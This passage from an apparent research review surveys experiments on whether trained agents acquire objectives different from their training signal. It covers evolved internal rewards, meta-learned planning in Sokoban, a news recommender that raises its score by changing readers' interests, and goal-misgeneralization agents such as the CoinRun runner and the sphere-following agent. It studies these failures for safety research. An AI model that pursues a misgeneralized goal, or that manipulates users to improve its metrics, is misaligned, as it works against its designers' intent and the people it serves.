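| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
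|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While hungry, the agent lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward included a similar penalty. But agents that got too much reward for avoiding thirst kept drinking and did not eat enough.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one condition, there was no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a half-open box slightly less than a closed one, so agents spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes for no benefit, and already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

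This is a computer-testable version of the stubbed toe example from the evolution analogy. An agent that dislikes thirst doesn't have to discover that water eventually leads to meals. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the idea into a method in which designers choose an agent's internal goals by how well they serve the designers' goals. Others have since let the rewards evolve with less supervision. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit mutated reward functions and die of hunger or old age, and no central program selects which agents reproduce.

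All the methods in the 2009 study existed by 2016, and the study had already shown that a toy system could have an objective different from the outer one. But a Q-learning agent pursues whatever reward function its programmers install. The experiments show that an outer search will select a different goal when the agent has a built-in component for one, but they can't show whether gradient descent would create a goal inside a network without that component.

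### A recurrent agent that walked the wrong way

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), by Houthooft and colleagues at OpenAI, Berkeley and MIT, also put the inner objective in a separate component. Reinforcement learning agents normally adjust their weights to reduce a loss, a formula that a person has written. Houthooft and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network. Their program trained agents from scratch on slightly different versions of this loss network, then moved it toward the versions that had produced agents with higher rewards.

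On a set of simulated robots, agents learned faster with the evolved loss than with PPO, a standard algorithm. In several tasks they did so even though the evolved loss received no reward as input. The weight changes from the evolved loss had a correlation of only about 0.5 with those from PPO, so it was related to the usual objective but not a copy of it.

This experiment took a lot of computation. The evolution ran for 5,000 rounds of 256 agents, and each agent trained for about 2,000 to 66,000 steps. The total was between about 2.6 and 84 billion steps, compared with two million pulls for the bandit network of Wang and colleagues.

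A smaller result in the same paper matters more for meta-RL. To compare how well different methods generalized, Houthooft and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to targets that were always on its right, then put the targets on its left. One of the methods was RL², the recurrent meta-RL method of Duan and colleagues. The RL² agent succeeded extremely fast when the targets were on its right. When they were on its left, it still walked to the right, though more slowly.

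This February 2018 experiment had most of what a test for learned objectives needs. The network learned through changes in its activations. In training, "reach the target" and "walk right" had led to the same behavior. In the test they called for different behavior, and the agent kept some competence but went the wrong way. Houthooft and colleagues were comparing learning methods, however, and did not ask what objective the network had learned. They described the network as having overfit to its training tasks, and took its lower speed as a sign that it had detected unexpected rewards.

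The result is at best suggestive evidence of a different goal, because the agent may never have learned how to walk left. In another task from the paper, where a simulated robot had to run either forward or backward, RL² found the correct direction almost at once. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to use both directions if training includes both, but that task involved a different robot and different training. A lack of skill would have been a much less plausible explanation if the agent had walked left for some other purpose and still gone right when the target was on its left.

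### What the meta-learning studies of 2019 and 2020 measured

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which expanded a 2019 workshop paper, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike worried about systems that improve their scores by changing the world instead of doing the job better. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like, or by making them easier to predict. Designers may hope to prevent it from changing readers by having it consider only its immediate score. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this still works when an outer process selects among learners.

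In their simplest reinforcement learning test, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Let c be 1 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects. Its reward is:

$$r_t = c_{t-1} - \frac{1}{2}c_t - \frac{1}{2}$$

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect, and ordinary learners did.

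They then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. This happened even when replacement came after every round, so the cooperation was not simply the result of the outer process optimizing over a longer horizon. An agent that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous round too, which tends to raise its reward when selection happens.

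Even without the outer loop, ordinary Q-learning, again set to optimize only the current reward, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because of the same correlation between consecutive moves.

Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly prevented the problem, because the benefits of each learner's cooperation then went to another learner. This remedy did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only among those that were right more than 60% of the time.

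The techniques were all available by 2017. But the policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, the tendency to defect, so it could hardly contain an objective. The mismatch is also the reverse of the one Hubinger and colleagues described, because the designers wanted the narrow inner objective and the outer selection pulled behavior away from it.

The other studies from this time were about how meta-trained networks learn. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) described "outer optimisers" that build "inner optimisers" a month before *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared. In the first of its three experiments, networks had to learn a linear rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Such a rule can be split into parts, some with a stronger effect than others. An ordinary network learns the strongest parts first, because the time it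 takes to learn each part is inversely proportional to that part's strength. A recurrent network that had practiced on many such rules learned nearly all the parts of a new one at the same time.

Rabinowitz found the same contrast in nonlinear problems and in a form of bandit task. He gave safety as one reason the contrast matters, because people may deploy systems before they have finished learning, and a half-trained system's errors depend on what it learns first. These results are good evidence that the inner learning process can differ in kind from the outer one, but they concern the order in which a network learns and don't establish what objective that learning serves.

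The 2019 review by Ortega and colleagues argued that a fully trained network acts like an ideal Bayesian reasoner and tracks the same quantities in its activations. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Vladimir Mikulik had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* the year before, so he already knew the concept of a mesa-optimizer when he trained networks very like those of 2016.

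Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks for which they could calculate the ideal strategy. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, and each lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task and first compared the networks' behavior with that of the ideal agents, finding them almost indistinguishable.

To compare the computations, the researchers trained another network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. They did when the trained network's states were translated into the ideal agent's. In the other direction the match was sometimes poor, probably because the trained network remembered more than it needed. After 20 pulls on two arms, an ideal player only has to distinguish 1,771 possible combinations of wins and losses. But there are about 1.1 trillion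 possible sequences of pulls and results, and nothing in training forces a network to forget the order.

In a control on the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into those of the ideal agent. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, so the information is there whether or not the network uses it. The match in outputs is therefore better evidence than the match in states.

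The study also provides less evidence about planning than its title might suggest. The ideal bandit player in the comparison picks the arm with the higher Gittins index, and the program had computed those indices in advance. A network can therefore match this player without looking ahead. Nobody gave the networks a task in which the training reward and some substitute for it would favor different actions. The experiment could have been run in 2018, and it would have shown learned learning in more detail, but it would not have addressed the question of goals.

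A follow-up, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), which lists AI safety among its keywords, examined preferences more directly. An ideal Bayesian agent cares only about its average reward, so it is indifferent between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0. The experimenters altered the training so that agents became sensitive to risk and to situations they knew little about. They chose these attitudes in advance, so the results show that training can shape what a meta-trained agent prefers, but not that it does so by accident.

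### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The clearest accidental cases came from ordinary deep RL. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level in training, but they put it somewhere else in the test. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

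Unlike the agents in the 2017 lava gridworld, the CoinRun agent kept its skills, and an observer could predict its behavior much better by assuming its goal was to get to the right-hand end than by assuming its goal was to get the coin. This failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels.

The same group ran Matthew Barnett's experiment with keys and chests. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys even when they had far more than they could use. Some got stuck trying to reach the game's on-screen inventory, which showed pictures of the keys they had already collected.

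OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018, just before the 2019 cutoff, and the training algorithm was older. A simple maze would also have worked. But the agents in these experiments had little need to learn within a level, so the results don't show what happens when a network that has learned a learning procedure gets a misleading signal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an agent with memory that had to visit colored spheres in the correct order, which changed between episodes. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert that knew the order. In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received.

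The bandit networks also had memory and varied tasks, but the reward was their only clue to the right action. This agent always had an expert to follow, so it could do well without paying much attention to its rewards. Safety researchers in 2017 did not have the large 3D world it was trained in, but the essential parts of the setup can be reproduced on a small grid. These are a recurrent network, a reward input and a second, more convenient clue.

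Both studies inferred a goal from behavior, so a critic could fairly describe the CoinRun agent as having a habit of running right rather than a goal. The practical problem would remain, because the agent still used its skill to do something nobody intended.

### Planning inside a small network

Evidence of planning came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Rules that consider only the next move therefore tend to fail, which makes the game a better test of planning than a two-armed bandit.

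In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban. They gave it no model of the game and no built-in search, but let it update its internal state several times before each move. It played very well, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before starting, which would not help a fixed set of reflexes. The paper came out in January 2019, a few weeks after the period this report covers.

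Improvement with time is only behavioral evidence. In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and examined its activations with probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. They found that the activations represented moves the agent had not yet made, and that changing those activations changed what the agent did. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles early in a puzzle, which seemed to give it time to compute.

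Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the agent's plans as they formed. For each square of the board, they could use probes to read which way the agent planned to push a box from it. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced routes that would not work. The researchers could often steer the agent along a different route by writing that route into the activations.

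This is much stronger evidence than the two-step task had offered, because it doesn't depend on what a planner would choose. It also answers the doubt that anyone could find search in a small network, at least for one with a little over a million weights. The network comes close to being a mesa-optimizer, since it compares routes by whether they get boxes to targets. But as far as these experiments show, its goal was the one it was trained on. The whole board was visible from the start, so the network had no hidden facts to learn as it played.

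### What the networks of 2016 could have shown

Sorted by what they found, the experiments look like this:

| Experiment | Finding | Possible by the end of 2018? |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman; Singh and colleagues | Different goal, in a component built to hold one | Yes |
| RL² test by Houthooft and colleagues | Learned learning; perhaps a different goal | Yes, published that year |
| Krueger and colleagues | Behavior that departs from the assigned objective | Yes |
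| Rabinowitz; Mikulik and colleagues | Learned learning | Yes |
| Langosco and colleagues | Different goal | Yes, at least in a simpler game |
| Shah, Varma and colleagues | Different goal in an agent with memory | Only in a simpler version |
| Sokoban studies | Internal planning | Barely |

The networks of 2016 had already shown that a network can learn to learn. They were unlikely to have learned planning on a task as simple as a two-armed bandit. Probes existed by then, but a researcher who used them on the 48-unit network would most likely have found running estimates of each arm's reward. That finding would have been useful and would have prevented some of the argument in 2020, but it would have looked like a negative result.

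A different goal was well within reach. The bandit with a flashing light needed no technique that Wang and colleagues lacked, and later work gives some idea of how it might have turned out. Suppose that the flash and the payout agreed in training except in 1% of the games, where the flash favored the worse arm. With payout chances drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the better arm pays 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3, so a network that followed the flash would lose about 33 points in each of those games. Averaged over all games, the cost is:

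$$0.01 \times 100 \times \left(\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.33$$

That is about half a percent of a good player's score, a loss small enough to go uncorrected for a long time in training. If 10% of games were like this, the loss would be ten times as large. A researcher could have varied the percentage and plotted how often the network ended up following the light, much as Langosco and colleagues later did by moving the coin.

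A skeptic might have called the result contrived, with some justification, since the experimenter decides how often the two signals agree. The plot would have partly answered this objection by showing how much contrary evidence training must contain to keep a small network from learning the wrong goal, rather than only whether the network can learn it. A 48-unit network takes little enough compute to train hundreds of times.
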